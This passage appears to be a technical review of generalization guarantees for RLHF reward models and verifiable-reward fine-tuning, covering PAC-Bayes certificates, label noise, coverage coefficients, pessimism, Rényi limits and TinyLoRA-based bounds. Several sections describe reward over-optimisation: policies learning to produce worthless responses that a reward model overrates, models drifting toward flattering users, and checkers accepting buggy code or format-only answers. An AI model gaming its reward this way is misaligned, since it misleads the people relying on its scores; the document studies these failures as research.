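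The number of independent data points also depends on whether the certificate must cover new annotators. If the developer randomly assigns each prompt an annotator from a fixed group, the prompts can still count as independent, and the certificate covers new prompts judged by the same group. To cover new annotators as well, the developer has to treat each annotator as one data point. With 40 annotators, even an 80-bit description adds 87 percentage points to the bound. Testing a finished reward model on 40 new annotators would still add 19 points. Many labels from a small group are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict other people's preferences.

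A held-out test would again be simpler for the same annotators. If the developer reserves 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts and the reward model gets 25% of the comparisons on those prompts wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 27.7%, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 30.6% for the 80-bit adapter. But the PAC-Bayes certificate lets the developer train on all the comparisons.

The compressed network is also no longer Bayesian, because it gives each response a single score with no estimate of uncertainty. A developer who wants both a finite-sample guarantee and uncertainty estimates could instead use a small Bayesian final layer on a frozen network, as described earlier.

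Either certificate would apply only to comparisons like those in the training data. Tang and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons can improve the fit to that data, and that using comparisons closer to the policy's responses can reduce reward shift. They do not give a rule for how many labels to collect.

### Labels and what people want

A certificate for a reward model bounds the model's disagreement with the labels. Some labels are wrong, and the effect on the guarantee depends on the kind of mistake.

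Random mistakes are easier to account for. Suppose annotators pick the response they don't actually prefer 20% of the time, regardless of the prompt and responses. If a reward model disagrees with their real preferences at rate e, it disagrees with their labels at rate 0.2 + 0.6e. A bound of 32.1% on disagreement with the labels implies a bound of about 20% on disagreement with real preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* provides guarantees for training policies on preference data with similar kinds of noise, including mislabelled comparisons.

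Systematic mistakes are harder to correct. If annotators choose confident but wrong answers in 15% of comparisons, a reward model may learn to do the same. Adding this 15% to the 32.1% bound, the developer can conclude only that the model disagrees with what people would want on reflection at most 47.1% of the time. Even that requires knowing the 15% figure, which the developer cannot determine from the labels alone.

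Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a communication channel. A person wants something, forms a judgement about it, and expresses that judgement as a label. Information can be lost at both stages. The paper uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information, to derive a lower bound on error. If a person wants one of M equally likely things, and a wrong guess costs 1 and a right one 0, the error rate is at least

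1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M,

where C is the number of bits that the feedback carries about what the person wants.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 possibilities and the feedback carries 3 bits of information. Identifying one possibility takes 10 bits, so any system must guess wrong at least 60% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would require at least 8 bits of feedback. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Cao suggests that once a system has extracted what the feedback reveals, further training fits the quirks of the feedback, which may help explain why models learn to flatter users.

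The paper pairs this lower bound with a PAC-Bayes upper bound, in which the limit on the expected parameter KL grows in proportion to the number of examples. As with VRM, the margin does not shrink with more data, and at one bit per example it stays at or above about 0.59. The actual parameter KL could be much smaller than this limit, so a developer would do better to measure it directly.

The lower bound applies when each decision concerns a new target and the system gets one piece of feedback about it, but reward models usually learn about preferences that stay fairly stable across many comparisons. Ten independent yes-or-no labels about the same preference can carry up to 10 bits, so more labels can help. The formula is also weak for comparisons. With two possibilities, the lower bound is zero, and with the paper's construction for rankings of nine responses, the bound on the share of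 misordered pairs can't exceed 1/36.

More labels cannot help when every annotator misses the same problem. Suppose annotators compare pairs of programs, and one program in each pair has a security flaw that none of them can detect. If they choose the tidier-looking program, and tidiness is unrelated to the flaw, their labels carry no information about security. A reward model could predict these labels with a certified error rate of 5% and still prefer the flawed program half the time.

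## From reward-model error to the policy's true reward

The third inference, from low reward-model error to good policy behaviour, can fail even with correct labels and a tight bound, because the trained policy writes responses that differ from those in the comparisons.

Suppose the reference policy writes 100 different responses to a prompt, all equally often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model scores 99 of them correctly but gives a 1 to the other, which is worthless. That response appears in only 2% of random pairs, so the reward model's error rate is at most 2%. A policy that maximises the score will still learn to write the worthless response every time. Its average score is then 1, its true reward is 0, and its response KL is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

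### How over-optimisation grows

Researchers call this problem reward over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set up the standard experiment in 2023, with a gold reward model like the one Yang and colleagues later used. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the response KL, then levelled off or fell as the KL increased further. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, while policy size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

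Gao and his co-authors also varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used the proxies for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

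This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for one linear in M. A formula based on ln M explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results don't establish the exact form. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) was more clearly the better fit for the two larger proxies.

A simple theoretical model leads to the same form. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, no policy can improve on the reference policy's average reward by more than

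σ√(2 × the smaller of response KL and ln(1 + 2pM)).

With 50,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 4.6, so the gain is at most 3.0σ and a response KL above 4.6 nats can't raise this limit. With 5 million comparisons, the limit is 4.3σ. This hundredfold increase would cut the margin of a PAC-Bayes bound to a tenth if the parameter KL stayed the same, but it raises the limit on the policy's gain by only about 40%. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, including a Bayesian one. However, the assumption that rewards are independent is pessimistic. It implies that comparisons reveal nothing about responses the annotators never saw, whereas real reward models do generalise to new responses.

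### A bound with three terms

Tang and colleagues prove a bound that covers both the reward model and the policy. The developer samples n prompts, the policy writes k responses to each, and the reward model scores them on a scale from 0 to 1. From each score the developer subtracts β times the log ratio, the quantity whose average over the policy's responses is the response KL. Extreme log ratios can destabilise training, so the developer clips them to lie between −τ and τ. The average result is the measured objective. The true objective replaces the score with the true reward, leaves the log ratios unclipped, and averages over all prompts and responses. The two objectives differ by at most

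sampling error + reward-shift error + KL-clipping error.

The sampling error arises because the developer has only a limited number of prompts and responses. With probability 1 − δ it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) × [√(A/2n) + √(A/2nk)], where A = parameter KL + ln(8/δ).

This parameter KL is between distributions over the policy's weights, not the reward model's. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, a parameter KL of 500 nats gives a sampling error of at most 0.48, nearly half the reward scale. If the developer instead uses these prompts only to choose among 100 policies finished beforehand, the parameter KL is ln 100 and the bound falls to 0.07.

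Only this term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and quadrupling that number halves it. Extra responses per prompt reduce only the second square root. If every response takes the same amount of compute, Tang and colleagues find that one response per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, their formula gives an optimum of four responses per prompt.

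The reward-shift error is at most the coverage coefficient multiplied by the root-mean-square reward error. To see why, let w be the probability of a prompt and response under the new policy, divided by their probability under the source of the reward model's training data. The average reward error under the policy equals the average of w × error under the training source. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

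√(average of w²) × √(average of error²).

The first factor is the coverage coefficient. In the example with 100 responses, w is 100 for the worthless response and 0 for the others, so the coefficient is √(100²/100) = 10. The root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the product is 1, which equals the difference between the policy's score and its true reward.

The coefficient also rises when users' prompts are distributed differently from the labelled prompts. Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts are about programming, but 40% of users' prompts are. Even if the policy answers exactly as the reference policy does, the coefficient is √(0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 0.67²), or about 1.4. If the policy can write a response that had zero probability in the training source, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no information.

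The KL-clipping error is β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios. If β = 0.05 and 4% of responses exceed the threshold by an average of 5 nats, the error is 0.05 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.01. A higher threshold reduces this error but increases the factor 1 + 2βτ in the sampling error. For a policy fixed in advance and the numbers above, the threshold that minimises the total error clips about 4.4% of responses. More prompts reduce the clipping error only by allowing a higher threshold.

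### A reward error that nobody can measure

The reward-shift term measures error relative to the true reward, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't observe this error from comparisons. A PAC-Bayes certificate for the ranking error rate can't replace this term. If the true rewards of two responses are 0.9 and 0.8 and the reward model scores them 0.3 and 0.1, the model ranks them correctly but is off by 0.6 and 0.7. A certificate for the log loss is closer to what is required for the bound, but developers can't tell from comparisons whether all the scores for a prompt are too high.

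Some of these errors are harmless. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, though it does increase the error in the bound. Developers could shift the scores to remove these offsets if they knew the true differences in reward. Estimating those differences from choices requires assuming the Bradley-Terry model or something like it, which PAC-Bayes avoids.

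Tang and colleagues report no experiments and don't evaluate their bound for a trained policy, so the examples below assume a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1.

### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, the coverage coefficient has an exact formula when the prompts are unchanged, the reward model's training responses came from the same policy, and the scores are continuous. Let u be a response's rank among the policy's responses to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Selection multiplies the probability of a response by w = n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so the coefficient is

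n/√(2n − 1).

The table shows how far the average score of the selected responses can exceed their average true reward. One column gives the limit from the bound. Another is for a reward model that gives scores near 1 to worthless responses, which make up 1% of the total, and scores everything else correctly. The last is for independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and Gaussian true rewards with a standard deviation of 0.2. The root-mean-square error is 0.1 in both cases.

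| n | Coverage coefficient | Limit from the bound | Worthless top 1% | Independent Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | over 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The bound of 0.29 at n = 16 is a worst case, reached only if the reward model overrates its highest-scoring response by 0.56, a response at the 90th percentile by 0.11, and a typical response by almost nothing. The values in the Gaussian column are much lower, and the true reward in that case keeps rising with n because a higher score is always evidence of a better response. The decline in true reward that researchers observe in practice requires less favourable errors, such as those in the "worthless top 1%" column.

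From n = 200 onwards, the limit exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. Keeping the limit to 0.1 at n = 1,000 would require a root-mean-square error of 0.0045.

### The coefficient grows exponentially with response KL

When the prompts are unchanged and the training responses came from the reference policy, the coefficient is at least exp(response KL/2). The average of w² under the training source equals the average of w under the policy. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of ln w under the policy, which is the response KL.

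At 10 nats, the coefficient is therefore at least 148. With a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1, the bound would allow a gap of 14.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The bound is non-vacuous only if that error is below 0.007.

A small response KL doesn't guarantee a small coefficient either. Suppose the policy writes one response 1% of the time, and the reference policy writes it once in 10 billion. The response KL can be below 0.2 nats, but the coefficient is at least 1,000. Since the policy rarely writes the response, an error on it can change the average reward by at most 0.01, so the bound is very loose here.

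An assumption about how the errors are distributed can give a much lower limit. Aouad and colleagues apply the change-of-measure formula used in the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem to responses instead of weights. Their argument is about rewards, but it also works for reward errors. If the errors average zero under the reference policy and have Gaussian tails with standard deviation s, their average under the new policy is at most s√(2 × response KL). With s = 0.1 and a response KL of 10 nats, this limit is 0.45 instead of 14.8.

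However, the developer would have to know that very large errors are rare even among responses that the reference policy rarely produces. With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, a policy could concentrate on responses that make up 1 in 22,000 of the reference policy's output. A test set of 10,000 comparisons (20,000 responses) would contain about one such response.

### Pessimism

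One remedy is pessimism, which means penalising responses whose reward is uncertain, as in Laplace-LoRA reward models and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. Pessimism is well established in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps such a system from choosing actions for which it has little data.

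Suppose response A has a score of 0.70, give or take 0.05, and response B has a score of 0.90 but could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.00. An ordinary policy chooses the higher-scoring B, while a pessimistic one compares the lower limits, 0.65 and 0.40, and chooses A. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar example to show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, also fails to account for uncertainty.

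If every interval contains the true reward, the response with the highest lower limit has a true reward at least as high as that limit, which is at least as high as the best response's lower limit. Choosing it over the best response therefore loses at most the width of the best response's interval. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that pessimistic methods like this one need data that cover one good policy, while ordinary methods need data that cover every policy they might choose.

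This improves on the three-term bound because errors on bad responses no longer matter, as long as the intervals contain those responses' true rewards. But the guarantee only helps if the data cover good responses well. If B's true reward is 1.00 and A's is 0.65, a pessimistic policy that chooses A loses 0.35.

The intervals must also be valid for every response the policy could choose. As with any credible interval, their validity depends on the prior and likelihood, and a PAC-Bayes certificate can't confirm it. In the example with 100 responses, if the reward model gave the worthless response a narrow interval, the penalty would be almost zero and the policy would still choose that response.

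*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the best responses. Its lower confidence bounds reach their stated confidence level only as the number of comparisons goes to infinity, so they aren't finite-sample guarantees.

### Fresh comparisons from the new policy

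Another remedy is to reduce the coverage coefficient by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. If a fraction f of the training data comes from the new policy on the same prompts, w is at most 1/f, so the coefficient is at most 1/√f. With 10% fresh data it is at most 3.2, and with half it is at most 1.4, no matter how large the response KL is.

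In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models, each with a different share of comparisons between the policy's own responses. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback and used responses from other models. A stronger reward model labeled all the comparisons.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
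|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A certificate based on UltraFeedback comparisons could correctly put the first model's error rate near 24%, even though its error rate on the policy's responses was 41%. Training on a mix of the two sources improved accuracy on the policy's responses with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. But even the model trained only on the policy's responses had an error rate of about one third, so reducing the coverage coefficient doesn't by itself make the reward error small.

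The limit of 1/√f also applies only to the policy that supplied the responses, and that policy changes again once the developer trains it against the new reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains.

Once a policy is finished, the developer could ask people to compare its responses with the reference policy's. With 10,000 independent comparisons, the margin on the policy's win rate is 1.2 percentage points, as in the held-out test of a reward model. This guarantee needs neither a reward model nor a coverage coefficient, but it applies only to those people's judgements on that kind of prompt.

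### Limits on Rényi divergence

Response KL is an especially poor safeguard when scores have no upper limit. Suppose the reference policy's responses score above x with probability exp(−√x), which makes extreme scores much more common than under a Gaussian. A new policy could write responses that score over a million 1 time in 10,000, and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its response KL would be about 0.1 nats, but its average score would rise by at least 100. If it instead wrote responses that score over 100 million 1 time in 100,000, the KL would be about the same and the average score would rise by at least 1,000. The policy would gain nothing if the true reward did not rise with these scores. Researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

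*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the Rényi divergence instead. At order 2, this divergence is the logarithm of the average of w² under the reference policy. In the example with scores over a million, the divergence is about 980 nats, so even a generous limit would rule that policy out.

The best policy under this order-2 limit is also less extreme. It drops responses that score below a threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by the amount its score exceeds the threshold. A response 2 points above the threshold therefore gets only twice the multiplier of a response 1 point above, whereas under a KL penalty the multiplier grows exponentially with the score.

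Zhang and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits how much the average proxy score can rise, provided the probability of extreme scores falls fast enough. The theorem doesn't limit the gap between the proxy score and the true reward, so a policy could satisfy it while its true reward fell. The bound is also loose, because it allows a substantial rise in score even for a policy identical to the reference.

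The order-2 limit is more useful when combined with Tang and colleagues' result. If the prompts are unchanged and the comparisons came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient is exactly exp(D/2), where D is the order-2 Rényi divergence between the two sources of prompts and responses. Limiting the divergence to 2 nats for every prompt therefore keeps the coefficient to at most about 2.7, so a reward error of 0.1 allows a gap of at most about 0.27. The 2-nat limit permits about as much selection as best-of-14 sampling. The developer can control the coefficient directly, but still has to know the reward error.

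Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that limits on higher-order Rényi divergence reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL limit did. Common open reward models usually have fairly light tails on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially in one set of experiments and attacked the reward model in another. If a reward model's scores are between 0 and 1, they can't be inflated without limit, but the proxy score can still be wrong by as much as 1.

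### Stability under feature coverage

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability instead of the parameter KL. Stability measures how much the trained policy's objective on any prompt could change if the developer replaced one training prompt. If this change is always small, the algorithm can't overfit much to the whole training set.

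They prove that the trained policy's objective falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. This rate doesn't depend on the number of features used to describe responses. Their main assumption, feature coverage, is that the training prompts reveal nearly all the directions in feature space that a new response might use. The part they miss must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Feature coverage differs from the coverage coefficient, which concerns how often responses occur.

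The result removes a serious obstacle from the sampling term but doesn't address reward shift. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features and is available during training, so there is no reward-model error to amplify. They warn that using the guarantee in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

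To match the 1/√n rate, the proof also requires about n² steps of gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version, which takes less computation per step. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million or 10¹⁶ steps. Actual training may converge faster, but the paper's evidence comes from simulations, including problems with 24 and 32 dimensions, not from language models.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

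A reward model can also fail by training the policy too slowly, even if it ranks responses correctly. Razin and colleagues show that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. They measure the spread of these scores with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can be perfectly accurate and still give the policy almost no training signal.

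"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting where the policy has a separate parameter for every response, it also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

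To test this, they added a sixth reward model to the five described above. It ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Policies trained with it improved more slowly in true reward than policies trained with less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations are imprecise because there were few reward models, but they agree with the theory.

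In the first few passes, training on some proxies worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall. Accuracy therefore still matters for avoiding over-optimisation, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, which reward model produced the highest true reward depended on the language model. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with that score.

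## Bounding a policy's reward directly when answers can be checked

When a program can check the policy's answers, as in mathematics and programming, there is no learned reward model and so no reward-shift error. The remaining question is whether a policy that does well on its training prompts will also do well on new ones.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) contains the strongest certificates of this kind so far. Zhu, Alur and Kang fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, on four kinds of task. For each kind, they proved a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new prompts from the same source. These bounds are 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy.

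### From random answers to a fixed function

PAC-Bayes bounds are stated for models that have a definite loss on each data point. A policy picks its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The distribution of its answers also changes with every training step, whereas the proof requires the same data source for every model.

The Gumbel-max trick moves the randomness out of the policy. At each position, the policy gives every possible next token a score, and ordinary sampling picks a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The trick gives exactly the same probabilities by adding a random number to each score and picking the token with the highest total. Each random number is −ln(−ln u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token.

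Suppose the policy gives "7" a score of 1.1 and "8" a score of 0, which correspond to probabilities of 75% and 25%. If the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 1.3 and 0.9, and the policy writes "7" because its total is higher. If they are −0.3 and 1.5, the totals are 0.8 and 1.5, and it writes "8". Over many draws, the policy writes "7" about 75% of the time.

We can draw the random numbers for every token and position before the policy generates any text. For a given policy, the answer and its reward are then fixed functions of the prompt and these numbers. Neither the prompts nor the random numbers depend on the policy, so together they can serve as the data in the theorem. Nobody has to generate text this way in practice, because the proof only needs this procedure to be equivalent to ordinary sampling.

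The argument still works if the policy can query a database while answering, as long as the same query always returns the same result. It doesn't cover tools whose responses change over time, such as live web services, and ddkang lists these among the open problems.

### The theorem

The developer has m training prompts and describes the result of fine-tuning in C bits. To measure accuracy, the developer picks m₀ of the prompts at random and has the policy answer each one n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's accuracy on new prompts is at least

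measured accuracy − √[ln(3/δ)/2m₀] − (1 + 1/√n) × √[B/2m],

where B = C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ).

The term with m₀ allows for measuring accuracy on only some of the training prompts. The square root with B is the usual penalty for description length, and 2 ln C covers the cost of marking the end of the file. The factor 1 + 1/√n allows for luck in the sampled answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang used 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each, so this factor is 1.125. (The blog post gives 14,096 prompts, which would reduce the m₀ term from 2.2 points to 1.2.)

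### Fitting the fine-tuning into a kilobyte

With about 500,000 prompts and a target penalty of 0.1, the description can take up only a few kilobytes. According to ddkang, even the smallest standard LoRA adapter for this model is more than 500 times too large.

The researchers therefore used TinyLoRA, a method from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It factors each frozen weight matrix W by singular value decomposition and keeps only the r largest components, UΣVᵀ. The fine-tuned matrix is

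W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where the P's are small random matrices and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. The decoder can calculate U, Σ and V from the pretrained weights and regenerate the P's from a seed, so the file only has to contain the v's. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total.

Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, with a right-or-wrong reward. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. They suggest that supervised training has to fit every detail of a solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. The model may also know the mathematics already and need only a change of style, such as writing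 longer answers. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In another of their experiments, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%.

A policy with so few trainable numbers learns slowly from right-or-wrong rewards alone. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore first trained a teacher, a much larger LoRA adapter on the same model, with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then used on-policy distillation, in which the small student writes answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. Training the student directly on rewards instead lowered the bound by about 15% on average. The teacher's size does not add to the penalty, because the decoder needs only the finished student.

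Finally, they rounded each of the student's 3,984 numbers to one of five levels. The file stores the five levels in 80 bits, uses 4 bits to record which of ten options they chose for how many levels to use, and stores the rest with an arithmetic code. In mathematics, this code took 1.9 bits per number. In programming, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to the same level near zero, and the code took less than 1 bit per number. Using only two levels ruined the student's accuracy, and using many lengthened the file faster than it improved accuracy.

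### The certificates

The mathematics prompts range from high-school exercises to olympiad problems, and algebra software checks the final answers. In programming, the code must pass unit tests. The general-knowledge questions come from medicine, law, logic and other fields, and the answer must match exactly. In the fourth task, Text-to-SQL, the policy turns a question into a database query, which must return the same result as a reference query.

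The table gives the total penalty that the theorem implies for each description length.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

For mathematics, B is 5,377, so the square root containing B is √(5,377/912,570), or 7.68 points. Multiplying by 1.125 gives 8.64 points, and the m₀ term adds 2.24. Text-to-SQL has a slightly longer file but more than five times as many prompts, so its penalty is about half as large. These penalties are consistent with the reported gaps of 6 to 11 points between the bounds and the students' measured accuracy.

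The penalty for mathematics could be about a point smaller, at 9.8 points. The proof allows for the random numbers having influenced the choice of student, but the researchers sampled the 64 answers after training had finished. For a finished student, the average score on each of the 4,096 prompts is an independent observation of its accuracy on the training set. Hoeffding's inequality then covers the randomness in both the choice of prompts and the answers, without the Gumbel-max trick or the factor of 1.125. However, the researchers report the best of ten results, each with a different number of levels. If they compared all ten on the same 4,096 prompts, the m₀ term should allow for ten choices, which would add about half a point to the penalty.

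The largest improvement, 51 points, was in Text-to-SQL, where the original model got only about 5% of the questions right and the bound for the student is about 56%. The policy had to put its final query inside a particular pair of markers, so part of the improvement may come from learning the format. The certificate can't distinguish this from writing better SQL, since it covers only whether the checker accepts an answer. For the same reason, a program with a bug that the unit tests miss counts as correct.

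The certificates also apply only to the compressed student, sampled with the temperature and answer-length limit used in the evaluation. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of standard LoRA fine-tuning. Both a smaller model and a larger adapter did worse. With Qwen3.5-2B and a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the bounds were below that model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

It isn't yet clear whether the method would work for much larger models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance, which would make certificates easier to obtain. But they tested only mathematics, and their Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

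### Repeated and synthetic prompts

The theorem assumes that the prompts are i.i.d., but public datasets often reuse and rewrite each other's problems. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million training examples back to 20 original sources and found that most datasets for this kind of training are variants of a few shared collections. The mathematics prompts came from Eurus-2-RL, which reworks one of these collections, NuminaMath-CoT, and turns many of its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

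Merging and rewriting make near-copies within a single dataset more likely, though overlap between datasets doesn't prove that they exist. If the mathematics dataset consisted of 114,000 independent problems, each in four versions, the number of independent data points would fall to a quarter. The last term of the bound would then double from 8.6 to 17.3 points, bringing the total penalty close to 20 points.

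If a program generates each synthetic question independently, the certificate is valid for new questions from that program, though these may differ from what users ask. The Text-to-SQL questions, however, share 16,583 databases, with about 153 questions per database. As with preference labels from a fixed group of annotators, the certificate can cover new questions about the same databases. To cover new databases, the developer would have to treat each database as one data point. The penalty for description length alone would then be about 41 points, and the bound would fall from 56% to roughly 20%, which is still above the original model's 5%.

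### A base model that has seen the prompts

These certificates put the pretrained model in the decoder, which is valid only if its training did not use the prompts in the bound.

In an extreme case, the pretrained model has memorised the answers to all 456,285 mathematics problems but doesn't normally recite them. An adapter described in 100 bits might make it recite them. Its accuracy on the training prompts would then be 100% and the penalty only 3.3 points, so the formula would give a bound of about 97%. The student's accuracy on new problems could still be 25%. The short description doesn't prevent this because the memorised answers are in the decoder, which doesn't count towards the 100 bits.

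Real models show signs of a milder version of this problem. Some researchers found that Qwen2.5 models improved on well-known mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong, which rarely happened with Llama models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which it says contained problems from the benchmarks. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. Morris and colleagues mention the same possible explanation for their own Qwen results.

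This evidence is about Qwen2.5, while the certificates use Qwen3.5. But Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026, when NuminaMath-CoT and several of the general-knowledge datasets had been public for more than a year, so its developers may well have trained on them. If they did, the certificates for these two tasks are not strictly valid. The assumption is safer for a company that fine-tunes an open model on private data, which is the use ddkang has in mind.

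### The comparison with a held-out test

A developer could instead set aside 4,096 prompts, train on the rest, and have the finished policy answer each of the reserved prompts 64 times. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a bound for this case too. Because the policy doesn't depend on the reserved prompts, the description length drops out and the penalty is

(1 + 1/√64) × √[ln(2/0.05)/8,192],

or 2.4 points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average score on each prompt gives 1.9 points.

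A held-out test can also bound the teacher's accuracy, without any compression. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the student keeps 90% of that, or 54%. With the penalty for mathematics, the PAC-Bayes lower bound on the student's accuracy is about 43%. A held-out test would give a lower bound of 57.6% for the teacher, and the developer could keep the more accurate model.

The usual objection to a held-out test is that it takes data away from training, but 4,096 prompts are less than 1% of the mathematics dataset, and most of that dataset played no part in training. Each run took 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the teacher and student together used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 prompts. Even if all three learning rates that the researchers tried at each stage used different prompts, the total would be 76,800, or 17%. The remaining prompts could have served as a test set without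 reducing the training data. The measured accuracy in the PAC-Bayes bound is itself mostly accuracy on prompts that the student never trained on.

Contamination also undermines a held-out test if the base model saw the reserved prompts during pretraining. Using public benchmarks doesn't avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues compared training datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 training examples that closely matched a benchmark problem, many of them differing only in formatting. But a held-out test needs far fewer clean prompts than the PAC-Bayes bound, which needs hundreds of thousands. A developer could commission 4,096 new problems for a test after the base model's release. With 10,000 clean prompts, a description of 7,726 bits would lower the PAC-Bayes guarantee by more than 50 points.

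### Tests in other domains

Zhu, Alur and Kang used the held-out bound to test each student on the three tasks it hadn't trained on. All 12 bounds were non-vacuous, and nine were higher than the original model's accuracy on the same task. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a bound on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The Text-to-SQL student's bound on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's accuracy. No student trained on another task had a bound above 13% on Text-to-SQL.

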